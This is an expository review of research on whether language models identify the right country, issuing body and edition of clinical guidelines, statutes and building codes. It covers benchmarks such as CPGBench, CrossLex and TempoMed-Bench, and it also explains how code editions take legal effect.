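A model may give sound local advice without being able to identify the document it comes from. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured this with a test called CPGBench. They collected 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025, from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

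The researchers showed each conversation to eight models and asked them to pick out any clinical recommendation and give the title of the guideline behind it. The models picked out the right recommendation in 71.1–89.6% of conversations, but gave the right title in only 3.6–29.7%. GPT-5 gave the right title most often, followed by DeepSeek R1 at 13.2%. The other six were below 8%.

Tan and colleagues are too generous in treating recognition as a sign that a model knows the guideline. The recommendation was already in the conversation, so a careful reader who had never seen the guideline could have found it.

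Another part of CPGBench is a better test of what the models know. The researchers cut each conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and asked the model to reply. The weakest model's reply contained the recommendation in 21.8% of cases, and GPT-5's did in 63.2%. This test is strict, since a model that sensibly asked the patient another question first would fail. All eight models did slightly worse on 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, with GPT-5 falling to 61.3%.

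Most models were better at naming titles from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization than titles from elsewhere. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body. The models' strong results on British titles suggest that a guideline's prominence matters as well as its nationality.

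These results matter for scope labels, which state the country, issuing body and edition for which an answer holds. A model that can't identify the source of a recommendation it has just read may also mislabel advice it recalls from training. The title scores probably exaggerate the problem, because a model can know that advice comes from NICE without remembering the exact title. But a label also needs the edition, which CPGBench didn't test separately.

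A model needs less knowledge to use some labels than others. "I've assumed you live in England" only states an assumption, so it's useful even if the model then recalls the wrong rule. "According to NICE" is a claim about what a document says. If the model follows it with an American threshold, the person in Leeds has less reason to check that threshold than if the answer had no label. The lower loss for labelled answers in the previous section therefore applies only when the rule matches the label.

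### Citing the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Legal answers are easier to check against their sources, because a citation can point to a single section of a statute. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems posted on Reddit's legal advice forum, covering family, housing, employment, and crime and traffic. They removed signs of where each problem arose, then gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as a case in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

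| Place | Any mismatch between summary and provision | Major mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The researchers call these mismatches hallucinations, but only 0.5% of responses cited a law that doesn't exist. Usually the statute was real, but the model gave a section number that doesn't exist or a summary that didn't match the section.

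One model correctly answered that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection of the Civil Code. In a Sydney case about a defendant who flees before trial, a model cited a real section of an Act as the source of the court's power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section lets offenders go to the Supreme Court after the authorities revoke their parole.

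The lawyers compared each summary with its citation but didn't grade the answers, so the table doesn't show how often a user would have received bad advice. The Californian tenant, for example, would have got the right deadline even though the citation was faulty.

Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and graded the most common response. The more often a response recurred word for word, the less likely it was to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). A company could treat low repetition as a warning sign, but it would have to run the model several times for each question.

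### The same facts under three legal systems

Models from 2026 are much better at stating the law of a named place, at least in multiple-choice tests. The benchmark *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers the law of China, California and Germany. Its 6,149 questions, built from 385 sets of facts, deal with 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law.

For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership in China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany the contract may need a parent's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

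CrossLex tests knowledge of such facts in three ways. Some questions name one jurisdiction and ask for its rule. Others offer complete sets of conclusions, one for each jurisdiction, and the model must choose the correct set. In the hardest questions, the model must match a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction. The wrong options represent four kinds of error: confusing jurisdictions, swapping their rules, applying a familiar rule too widely, and citing the wrong authority.

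The models also had to cite the law. The citation score in the table combines the share of a model's citations that were correct with the share of the correct sources it cited.

| Model | One named jurisdiction: correct | One named jurisdiction: citation score | All three jurisdictions matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 60.0% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 60.6% | 86.9% |
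| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 46.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 52.2% | 27.6% |

All six models also scored at least 97% when choosing among complete sets of conclusions. They therefore usually picked the right rule but cited its source much less reliably, as in CPGBench. Giving models retrieved legal texts led to only a limited improvement in answers that were both correct and well sourced.

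The near-perfect scores are partly due to how Yang and colleagues built the test. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. This process removed many faulty questions, but also ones that strong models get wrong, including any about obscure local law.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low matching scores to confusion between legal systems, but this is doubtful for two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 matched each individual jurisdiction correctly about half the time (47–51%) and all three correctly 44% of the time, so it usually got either everything right or nearly everything wrong. A model that had only swapped China and Germany would still have got California right. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern, and earlier models from both companies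 had helped to select the questions. A problem with the answer format could explain these results better than ignorance of the law.

Llama 3.3's errors look more like real confusion. It matched California to the correct conclusion 78% of the time, Germany 66% and China 42%. When a question named only one jurisdiction, the model scored between 94.8% and 97.4% for all three. It could usually pick out the Chinese rule when asked for it alone, but often gave China the wrong conclusion when the other jurisdictions' rules were among the options.

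### Why models default to American standards

Bazerbachi and colleagues tested three general models from developers on three continents, and all three favoured American guidelines. The researchers think the main cause is almost certainly the training text, in which English and American sources dominate. The result fits a cause that the companies share, such as text from the public internet, but doesn't prove it, because they may share other things, including training data written by one another's models.

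Models may default to Western practice more broadly, not just to American guidelines. Bui and colleagues describe a benchmark, Africa Health Check, on which medical models kept recommending Western treatments where local health systems would prescribe something else. A shortage of text about local practice would also explain this, though the benchmark didn't test the cause.

Curran and colleagues found errors in 39% of responses in which models cited Australia's Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in every response that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law. The researchers suggest that a state law appears less often in the training text, and cite earlier research showing that models make more mistakes about rarely mentioned subjects.

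Housing law was also harder than employment law in the other cities, so the subject explains part of the difference in Sydney. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points in Los Angeles and London, and 37 in Sydney. The shortage of text could explain much of the rest, but Curran and colleagues had no access to the training data and didn't set out to establish a cause.

In CrossLex, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 95% of questions about Chinese law correctly, 90% about California and only 57% about Germany. In CPGBench, GPT-5 named more guideline titles than the Chinese models in most regions, but not for mainland China. Both results could be explained by Chinese developers training on more Chinese text. If so, a model's weak spots would depend on its developer as well as on the internet as a whole.

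Hisada and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation directly. They compared models with versions trained further on Japanese text, and found that the extra training substantially improved answers grounded in Japanese practice. It may also have improved the models' Japanese in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of local rules. Training in step-by-step reasoning helped as well, which suggests that models sometimes have the local knowledge but fail to apply it.

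Yang and colleagues also trained small models on CrossLex questions, and the models' citations became much better. The test used new facts but probably the same 55 legal issues, so the models could have learned the right statute for each issue during training. The improvement shows that a shortage of local sources is fixable, but not that it caused the original errors. Researchers could settle the cause by training two otherwise identical models on different mixes of American and foreign guidelines and comparing their defaults, but none of these studies did.

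Citation patterns may strengthen the effect of the training text. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research received 30.6% of all citations. No other country's research reached 15%, even in that country's own guidelines. The influence of these citation patterns on models is conjecture. The argument also has a gap, because a model trained on a French guideline that cites American trials still learns the French recommendation.

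Human raters are another proposed cause. Companies pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that many raters judge answers by American rules, but they didn't test this, and their source is a magazine article about the rating industry. Raters' preferences might explain why a model uses the American guideline when the user names none, but they don't easily explain why it gets a named French guideline wrong and then follows it once the text is attached.

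Bazerbachi and colleagues also blame European privacy law, which makes it harder to publish medical data. The law may well affect models trained on patient records, but it's a weaker explanation for errors about guidelines, which contain no patient data and which many issuing bodies publish openly.

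## Which edition of a standard is in force

On 1 January 2026, Pennsylvania switched to the 2020 edition of the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had already published the 2023 and 2026 editions. An electrician in Pennsylvania who asked a language model about "the current code" that week needed the 2020 edition. The date comes from the *NEC® Adoption List*, a state-by-state table maintained by Mike Holt Enterprises, a private training company.

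The newest edition of a standard is often the wrong one to use, because five different dates can matter. Publication is the day the issuing body releases the text. Adoption is the day a government or other authority decides to use it, and legal effect begins on the day people may or must follow it. The transition ends when the older edition stops being acceptable. The fifth date is when the relevant events happened, such as the day somebody applied for a permit, dismissed an employee or treated a patient.

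An edition's publication, adoption and effective dates can be far apart. NEMA's *Implementation of the National Electrical Code* (2020), a table from the American association of electrical manufacturers, shows that Alabama adopted the 2014 edition on 31 May 2016 and that it took effect on 1 July. TDLR (2025), the Texas licensing department, said it would wait about a year after NFPA approved the 2026 edition so that electricians and inspectors had time to train on the changes.

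During a transition, two editions can both be correct. Electrical Safety First's *IET & BSI publish Amendment 4 (2026) to BS 7671:2018* (2026) explains that British electricians could use the latest amendment to the national wiring standard from its publication on 15 April 2026. According to BSI, the national standards body, the previous version stayed valid until 15 October. An electrician working in July could use either. Both versions have "2018" in their title, so that year alone doesn't show which version is meant.

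### How a private code becomes local law

Most American states and cities set their electrical code by passing a short rule that names an edition of NFPA's code and lists any changes. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, because the rule makes an outside document binding without reprinting it.

Some governments examine each new edition closely. Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee* (2025) lists the edition's changes one by one for a state committee to consider. Texas law requires the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR) to adopt each revised code, but TDLR's *Electricians News Articles* reports that the state adopted the 2026 edition with a limited exception for certain outdoor outlets. Texas cities can also add amendments, so the published code may not match the law in a particular city.

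By early December 2026, Mike Holt Enterprises listed ten states that had adopted the 2026 edition, although it wouldn't take effect in Washington until 31 December. Another 18 used the 2023 edition, 14 the 2020 edition and Tennessee the 2017 edition. Indiana used the 2008 edition for commercial buildings and the 2017 edition for one- and two-family homes. The other six had no general statewide adoption and left the choice largely to local governments. A model that always cited the newest edition would have named the statewide code correctly in only nine states.

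Lists of which edition each state has adopted can disagree. Morris (2026), in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, counted six states on the 2026 edition in September, but the effective dates in Mike Holt Enterprises' list imply eight. Morris also described Vermont as still adopting the 2023 edition, which the list shows in effect there since November 2025. Such lists help a reader find a state's own rule, but the rule itself determines which edition is in force. A model also can't assume that a state adopts every edition, since Wisconsin went straight from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition.

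A requirement can also change while the edition stays the same. *Sept. 1 Deadline Looms for Code Changes on Outdoor Outlets, GFCIs* (2026), from the American home builders' association NAHB, describes a temporary exception to the electrical code's rule that outdoor heating and cooling equipment must have a ground-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the power when current leaks to earth. The exception was due to expire on 1 September 2026, so where the rule applied without local changes, a builder could face different requirements for the same air conditioner in August and September.

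### Regulations that cite an old edition

American federal regulations can keep an old edition in force for many years. A regulation that incorporates a document must state the document's title, date and edition, according to the official text at eCFR. FindLaw's *§ 1.51.1 Policy* (2025) reproduces the rule that incorporation covers only the approved edition and excludes later revisions. Without this rule, a private committee could change federal law by publishing a new edition. The drawback is that an agency must make a new rule each time it wants to update the reference.

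Hospital fire safety is an example. NFPA also publishes the Life Safety Code, which covers protections such as escape routes, fire doors and sprinklers. A new edition appears every three years, according to the hospital accreditation body DNV (2016). In May 2016 CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes, adopted the 2012 edition in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Fire Safety Requirements for Certain Health Care Facilities* (2016). By then NFPA had published the 2015 edition, and it has since published the 2018, 2021 and 2024 editions.

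In January 2025, the regulation for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, still named the 2012 edition and four interim amendments that NFPA issued between 2011 and 2013, according to FindLaw's *§ 42.485.623 Condition of participation* (2025). The federal health department, HHS, also lists the 2012 edition as the requirement for ordinary hospitals, hospices and long-term care facilities, with certain exceptions. A model that discards the 2012 edition because NFPA has replaced it is discarding the edition that federal law requires.

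### Which event fixes the edition

A building project can take years, so a government that changes its code must decide what happens to projects already under way. Australian states and territories have made different choices about the 2025 edition of the National Construction Code. The ACT Government, which governs the area around Canberra, says ministers agreed to the edition in October 2025 and a preview appeared on 2 February 2026. States could adopt it from 1 May. The table shows their positions in May 2026, mainly from Design Matters' *NCC Updates* (2026), a guide by a trade body for building designers.

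| State or territory | 2025 building code | Use of the 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Tasmania | In force from 1 May 2026 | Possible for some projects already well advanced |
| Australian Capital Territory, Western Australia | Optional from 1 May 2026, generally mandatory from 1 May 2027 | Optional until then |
| New South Wales, Queensland, South Australia | In force from 1 May 2027 | Required until then |
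| Northern Territory | Not adopted | Required until the next edition appears |

In South Australia, the edition in force also depends on the volume. PlanSA's *State updates* says the state adopted the plumbing volume on 1 May 2026, a year before the building volumes take effect. *National Construction Code 2025 Update* (2026), from Tasmania's building regulator, CBOS, reports that the state's lower house had passed a bill to pause the whole edition, but the upper house hadn't voted by the start date, so the new code took effect. A model that had read only about the lower house's vote could easily have reported a delay.

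The event that fixes the edition also varies. In the Australian Capital Territory it is normally building approval, though a developer who lodged a planning application before 1 November 2026 may be able to choose between the two editions for longer. Builders there can't mix requirements from the two. In Victoria the edition depends on how far the design had progressed by 1 May 2026. Design Matters tells designers that projects already under way can continue under the old code, but BPC, the Victorian regulator, treats this as an exemption that the building surveyor may grant.

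Two authorities can use different events to decide which edition applies to the same job. For the 2023 electrical code, TDLR's *2023 National Electrical Code is Almost Here!* (2022) applied the new edition to work started on or after 1 September 2023, and defined the start as the day an electrician begins installing materials in the building. Houston Permitting Center's *2023 National Electrical Code is NOW Effective* (2023) applied it to permit applications submitted on or after that date. A contractor who applied in August and began wiring in October would therefore have been under the 2023 edition by the state's rule but the previous edition by the city's. TDLR also told electricians to follow city permitting requirements, but that doesn't clearly resolve the conflict, so the contractor would have needed to ask the city.

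#### A worked example

The council of Alder Creek, an invented town, adopted the 2020 electrical code effective 1 January 2022 and the 2023 code effective 1 January 2025. NFPA has published the 2026 edition, but the town hasn't adopted it. In this example, the edition in force on the day of the permit application governs the whole job.

| Permit application | Newest edition published by then | Edition that governs |
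|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2023 | 2020 |
| December 2026 | 2026 | 2023 |

The newest edition applies to neither permit. The edition the town uses today applies to the new permit but not to the 2024 one, even if the inspector doesn't visit that job until 2026.

This example assumes that the application date determines the edition, but some places use a different date, which can change the answer. If an owner applied in November 2024 and the electrician started in February 2025, the 2020 edition would govern under that assumption, but the 2023 edition would govern under a rule like the Texas one, which uses the day work starts. The town's amendments matter too. If the council deleted a requirement for outdoor outlets when it adopted the 2023 code, a model that quoted the published text would name the right edition but give the wrong rule.

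### Statutes and court decisions

Courts usually apply the statute that was in force when the events happened. A tenant whose landlord kept a deposit in 2023 normally needs the 2023 deposit rules, even if the legislature has since rewritten them. People can obey only the rules that exist when they act, and they plan contracts and insurance around those rules.

*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) is a leading American case on whether a new law applies to earlier conduct. An employee had suffered sexual harassment at work, and while her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that allowed new kinds of damages for such claims. The US Supreme Court refused to apply those damages to conduct from before the law.

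There are several exceptions. A legislature can apply a civil statute to past events if it says so clearly and stays within constitutional limits. New rules of procedure often apply to cases already under way, and courts generally use current law when they issue orders about future conduct. Governments generally can't punish an act that was lawful at the time, but under European human rights law, a defendant benefits from a lighter penalty that the legislature introduces after the offence and before the final judgment.

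Court decisions work differently from statutes. When an American or English appeal court overrules a precedent, it usually treats its new interpretation as what the law meant all along and applies it to earlier events if the case is still open. So the tenant may need both the 2023 text of the statute and a 2026 decision interpreting it. A model that used only sources from 2023 would miss the decision.

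### When a new clinical guideline reaches patients

Clinical guidelines rarely have a date of legal effect. A doctor in Boston could follow the new American blood pressure guideline on the day it appeared in August 2025. But hospitals must first revise their protocols and software, and insurers and national bodies have their own timetables.

A new recommendation can be published more than a year before it takes legal effect. In May 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the starting age for routine bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45. Under federal law, most private plans must cover a newly recommended service without charge, but only from the first plan year that begins at least a year after the recommendation. For plans that ran from January to December, that meant January 2023. In mid-2022, a 46-year-old deciding whether to get screened needed the new recommendation, but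 the old one might still have determined whether the insurer had to pay.

Quality measures can lag behind guidelines too. For years after the 2017 American guideline set a goal of below 130/80, a patient's blood pressure still counted as controlled if it was below 140/90 under the standard measure for comparing American health insurers. In England, the health service normally has three months to fund a medicine after NICE recommends it in a formal appraisal, but that deadline doesn't apply to recommendations in NICE's clinical guidelines.

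The latest guideline from the relevant body is usually the right starting point for a question about treatment today. Whether a doctor was negligent, however, depends on what doctors knew at the time of treatment. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, an English case from 1954, two patients had been paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors didn't know of that danger in 1947, although it was well known by 1954.

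### A procedure for choosing the edition

The following steps work for all three fields, once the model knows the jurisdiction.

1. Identify what the standard must govern: the type of building, the legal claim or the medical decision. Indiana's electrical code shows why the category can matter as much as the place.
2. Find the statute, regulation or local ordinance that gives the standard legal force, and note the edition it names. If the standard is only advisory, find the latest version from its issuing body, and check whether the hospital or insurer concerned has adopted it.
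3. Write down when each candidate edition took effect and when any transition ended. The publication date is not a substitute for either.
4. Find out which event decides between them, such as a permit application, the start of work or a dismissal, and get the date of that event.
5. Select the edition in force on that date, then check for transitional rules that allow or require a different one.
6. Add local amendments, interim amendments and temporary exceptions that applied on the same date. For a legal question, also check later court decisions.
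7. Compare the candidate editions on the point at issue if a date is missing. If they agree, answer. If they differ, ask for the date or give the answer for each period.
8. State the edition and the date the answer relies on.

The last two steps save effort in ordinary conversations. A homeowner with a simple wiring question may not know when the contractor applied for a permit, and often won't need to, because much of a code stays the same between editions. A model working from memory will have the most trouble with steps 2 and 3, since a town can adopt an old edition long after the model's training cutoff. With a search tool, the model can look up the ordinance and then filter documents by date.

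### What tests on building codes have found

Research on language models and safety codes has mostly tested whether models can answer questions about one known code. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Hong Kong's fire code. The researchers used GPT-5 to draft questions, and two local architects and a fire engineer checked them. The final set had 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones.

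The researchers gave 12 models the multiple-choice questions twice, once naming the Hong Kong code and once without naming any place. Practising architects and fire engineers then rated the answers to the open-ended questions from four models, one of which was run in two modes. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, no place named | Experts' accuracy rating for open answers |
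|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90.0% | 83.8% | Not rated |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning mode | 89.3% | 86.0% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 73.0% | 57.4% |

Across all models and modes, naming Hong Kong raised multiple-choice scores by only about 2.5 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that many questions need general fire-safety knowledge more than local rules. For example, in one question an office tenant wants to route a fire escape through a locked room that holds paper and solvents, which a model could rule out without ever having seen the Hong Kong code.

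Another sample question is whether the main door of a restaurant with 80 patrons may open inwards. It may not, because Hong Kong requires doors serving more than 30 people to open in the direction of escape. The usual American threshold is about 50, so a model that applied American rules would give the same answer. A question about 40 patrons would have shown which country's rule the model was using.

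The open questions were harder. A fully accurate answer got 100%, one that left out critical information got 60%, and one with made-up content got 30%, so the ratings aren't the share of answers that were right. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed widely about the answers. Some raters marked answers down because they knew an AI had written them. The experts gave all the models higher marks for clarity (79.4% for Claude Opus 4.5) than for accuracy, so a reader could easily mistake a well-written answer for a correct one.

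The models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better. The benchmark also can't show whether a model's errors came from using an old edition. The questions came from the 2024 version of the code, but the prompts called it only the 2011 code, after the year in its title. If a model answered from memory of the original text, the researchers would have counted its answer on any point that had since changed as an ordinary mistake.

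*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of finding the passage in Canada's national building code that answers a question. The researchers built 1,436 sets of a question, an answer and a supporting passage. Elasticsearch, a search engine that mainly matches words, was the most reliable method, and further training on the code helped models write more relevant answers.

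The Canadian system starts from a code that the researchers chose. But the national code is only a model, which provinces and territories adopt at different times and with their own changes. A system could find the right passage in it and still give a builder in Ontario the wrong rule.

Neither study asked a model to choose between editions. Adoption records would make such a test fairly easy to build. Researchers could pick wiring questions on which the editions differ and ask each one for Pennsylvania and Texas, with permit dates before and after each state changed editions. They would need to confirm the changeover dates in each state's own rules, because the published lists disagree about Vermont.

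## Why models recall superseded guidance

If our 45-year-old lives in Boston, a model trained before August 2025 can give them only the 2017 blood pressure advice from memory. But models also repeat guidance that was superseded years before their training cutoff, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

### How old guidance stays in the training text

When an issuing body revises a guideline, most of the textbooks, hospital leaflets, news stories and forum posts that quote the old edition stay in circulation. The 2017 American blood pressure guideline was current for nearly eight years, until a new edition replaced it in August 2025. If people wrote about each edition at the same yearly rate, training data collected up to August 2026 would contain almost eight pages on the old advice for each page on the new. Training teaches the model to predict all of those pages, and usually nothing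 marks the older advice as superseded.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of thousands of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane is an international organisation that pools the medical studies on a question and updates its conclusions as evidence arrives. The earliest reviews appeared most often, and the typical count fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

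Adding recent data doesn't necessarily stop a model from favoring older text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 to measure which month's text each model predicted best, which it calls the model's effective cutoff. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from general web crawls, and a crawl made in 2023 can contain copies of articles dating back to 2016. Software for removing duplicates often missed copies that differed by only a few edits.

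Some models in the study matched their stated cutoff date. Their developers trained them on the Pile, a dataset that deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer could repeat current guidelines in the same way, but would first have to work out which ones are current.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open model whose training data keeps only the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-identical pages. This should help when a website edits a page in place. It probably helps less with guidelines, because a thoroughly rewritten edition isn't a near-copy of the old one, so both stay in the data. The crawl date is also only the date the software visited a page, which may be years after somebody wrote it.

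### Misjudging the cutoff and the date

Models are unreliable at identifying their knowledge cutoff and today's date. With both dates, a model could at least warn the user that a newer edition might exist.

Developers usually publish a single training cutoff, although models are trained in several stages on text from many sources. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. A model may also give too early a cutoff when asked, and then make up details about events well after its training ended.

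Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, using 2,226 dated American facts such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on facts dated after mid-2021, but claimed to know facts up to early 2023. GPT-5 understated its knowledge, claiming to know only 38% of the facts but answering 76% correctly on a harder subset, where repeating last month's figure wouldn't work. Exact prices are harder to retain than a guideline's main advice, so these dates don't apply to medical guidelines. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of whether its knowledge of a guideline is current.

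A separate problem is that a model can't tell today's date from its weights. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the year a model states when asked from the year its grammar implies. To find the year implied by grammar, the researchers gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "will". Across 13 models, the year at which the tense switched was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Models learn this use of tense from the bulk of their training text. They later learn which year to state from example questions and answers. When the researchers shifted every year in those examples, the stated year shifted by the same amount.

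Companies often put the date in the system prompt, but this solves only part of the problem. Researchers tested a small model trained to use such a prompt on 351 different years. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time but switched tenses at the right year only 1.7% of the time. The best of nine other open models switched correctly 53.3% of the time. A model told that it is December 2026 may therefore give the date correctly and still write about 2025 as the future. It may also treat the last edition it learned as the latest one, though the experiment didn't test that.

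### Choosing between old and new recommendations

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, the most direct test of models' recall of superseded guidance. The researchers gathered 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines from a public archive and used language models to arrange them into 3,411 series, each containing one organisation's successive guidelines on one topic. Where the archive held the full text of both an old and a new version, another model extracted the differences between them.

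This produced 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know". The researchers asked 14 models each question with the options in three different orders. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Distractor | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% |
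| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68% | 15.58% | 6.33% | 24.36% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.51% | 22.98% | 14.98% | 4.53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% |

The remaining answers, about 9% for the OpenAI models, were invalid. When GPT-5 chose one of the three wrong recommendations, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. The stronger model's mistakes were therefore mostly about the edition, while the weaker model also made many ordinary medical mistakes. GPT-4o scores poorly in the first column mainly because it often declined to answer. When it did pick a recommendation, it picked the current one 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.

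Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text, which fits the counts of Cochrane reviews. There may be no sharp drop because guidelines usually follow trials published earlier, so a model may have learned the evidence before the recommendation existed. In a multiple-choice test, it can also pick a likely answer it has never read. Users may therefore also get superseded advice on guidelines revised a year before the cutoff.

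#### Asking for an older version

The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25.37% and 53.89% of what it was on current guidance. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 79.7% to 37.73%. This matters wherever an older edition is still in force, or when somebody wants to judge a past treatment by the guidance of its day.

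Models in the test favoured the newer version, perhaps because many of the "current" guidelines, some dating back to 2008, have had years to gather citations. Old guidance has been repeated for longer, but that advantage probably fades as people write about its successor, so a model would be most likely to give superseded advice soon after a revision. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget historical guidance. The models may also have given too little weight to the year in the question and answered with whichever version they had learned best.

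Another part of the study tested whether models agreed with the old and new recommendations as of every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right year in only 3.64% of cases, and its answers formed no coherent pattern in 78.18%. The test is too strict for these results to show much. Each case needs 54 answers, so a model with a 98% chance of getting each one right would get all of them right in only about a third of cases. The percentages also imply that there were only 55 cases. The ideal pattern also requires the model to accept the old recommendation as far back as 2000, even if the guideline containing it came out later.

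#### What search tools changed

Giving the models search tools changed their accuracy by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points, which the paper's abstract mislabels as percentages. The largest drop was in GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance, which fell from 79.70% to 76.55% with a research agent called Biomni. The largest gain was in its accuracy on historical guidance, which rose from 37.73% to 51.87% with a set of tools called ToolUniverse. ToolUniverse also raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting pages.

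The 79.70% doesn't match the 70.69% in the table above, apparently because this comparison leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers. Excluding them gives almost exactly the reported starting figures for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. If so, the comparison would miss any effect of the tools on how often a model gives a usable answer.

### Real and invented revisions

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues turned Cochrane reviews of medical evidence into 16,501 questions, each with the verdict "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In 512 cases, a later review changed the verdict. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 it found that they may help a little.

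Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32.0–40.6% of these 512 questions. The paper concludes that all of them rely on outdated knowledge, but a model guessing at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. OLMo 2 (32.0%) and Llama 3.3 (32.2%) did no worse than chance, while GPT-4o (39.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) did somewhat worse. The models' explanations are better evidence of reliance on outdated knowledge, because they often cited reviews that were at least ten years old. On the full set of questions, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training ran to 2023, so the training cutoff can't explain a decline that began after 2016.

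*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models with DriftMedQA. This dataset pairs each of 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines with an invented "outdated" version that changes a detail such as an age limit or a drug. A language model placed every recommendation, real and invented, in 11 patient scenarios, ten of which added a complication such as a patient's own diagnosis or money problems. The seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the resulting 4,290 scenarios.

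GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Ministral-8B, a small French model, rejected 80% of the altered advice but, judging by its overall score, endorsed no more than about 40% of the current advice. The models evidently differed widely in how readily they agreed with any advice. GPT-4o had the best average of the two rates, at 65%, while a model that endorsed everything would have scored 50%.

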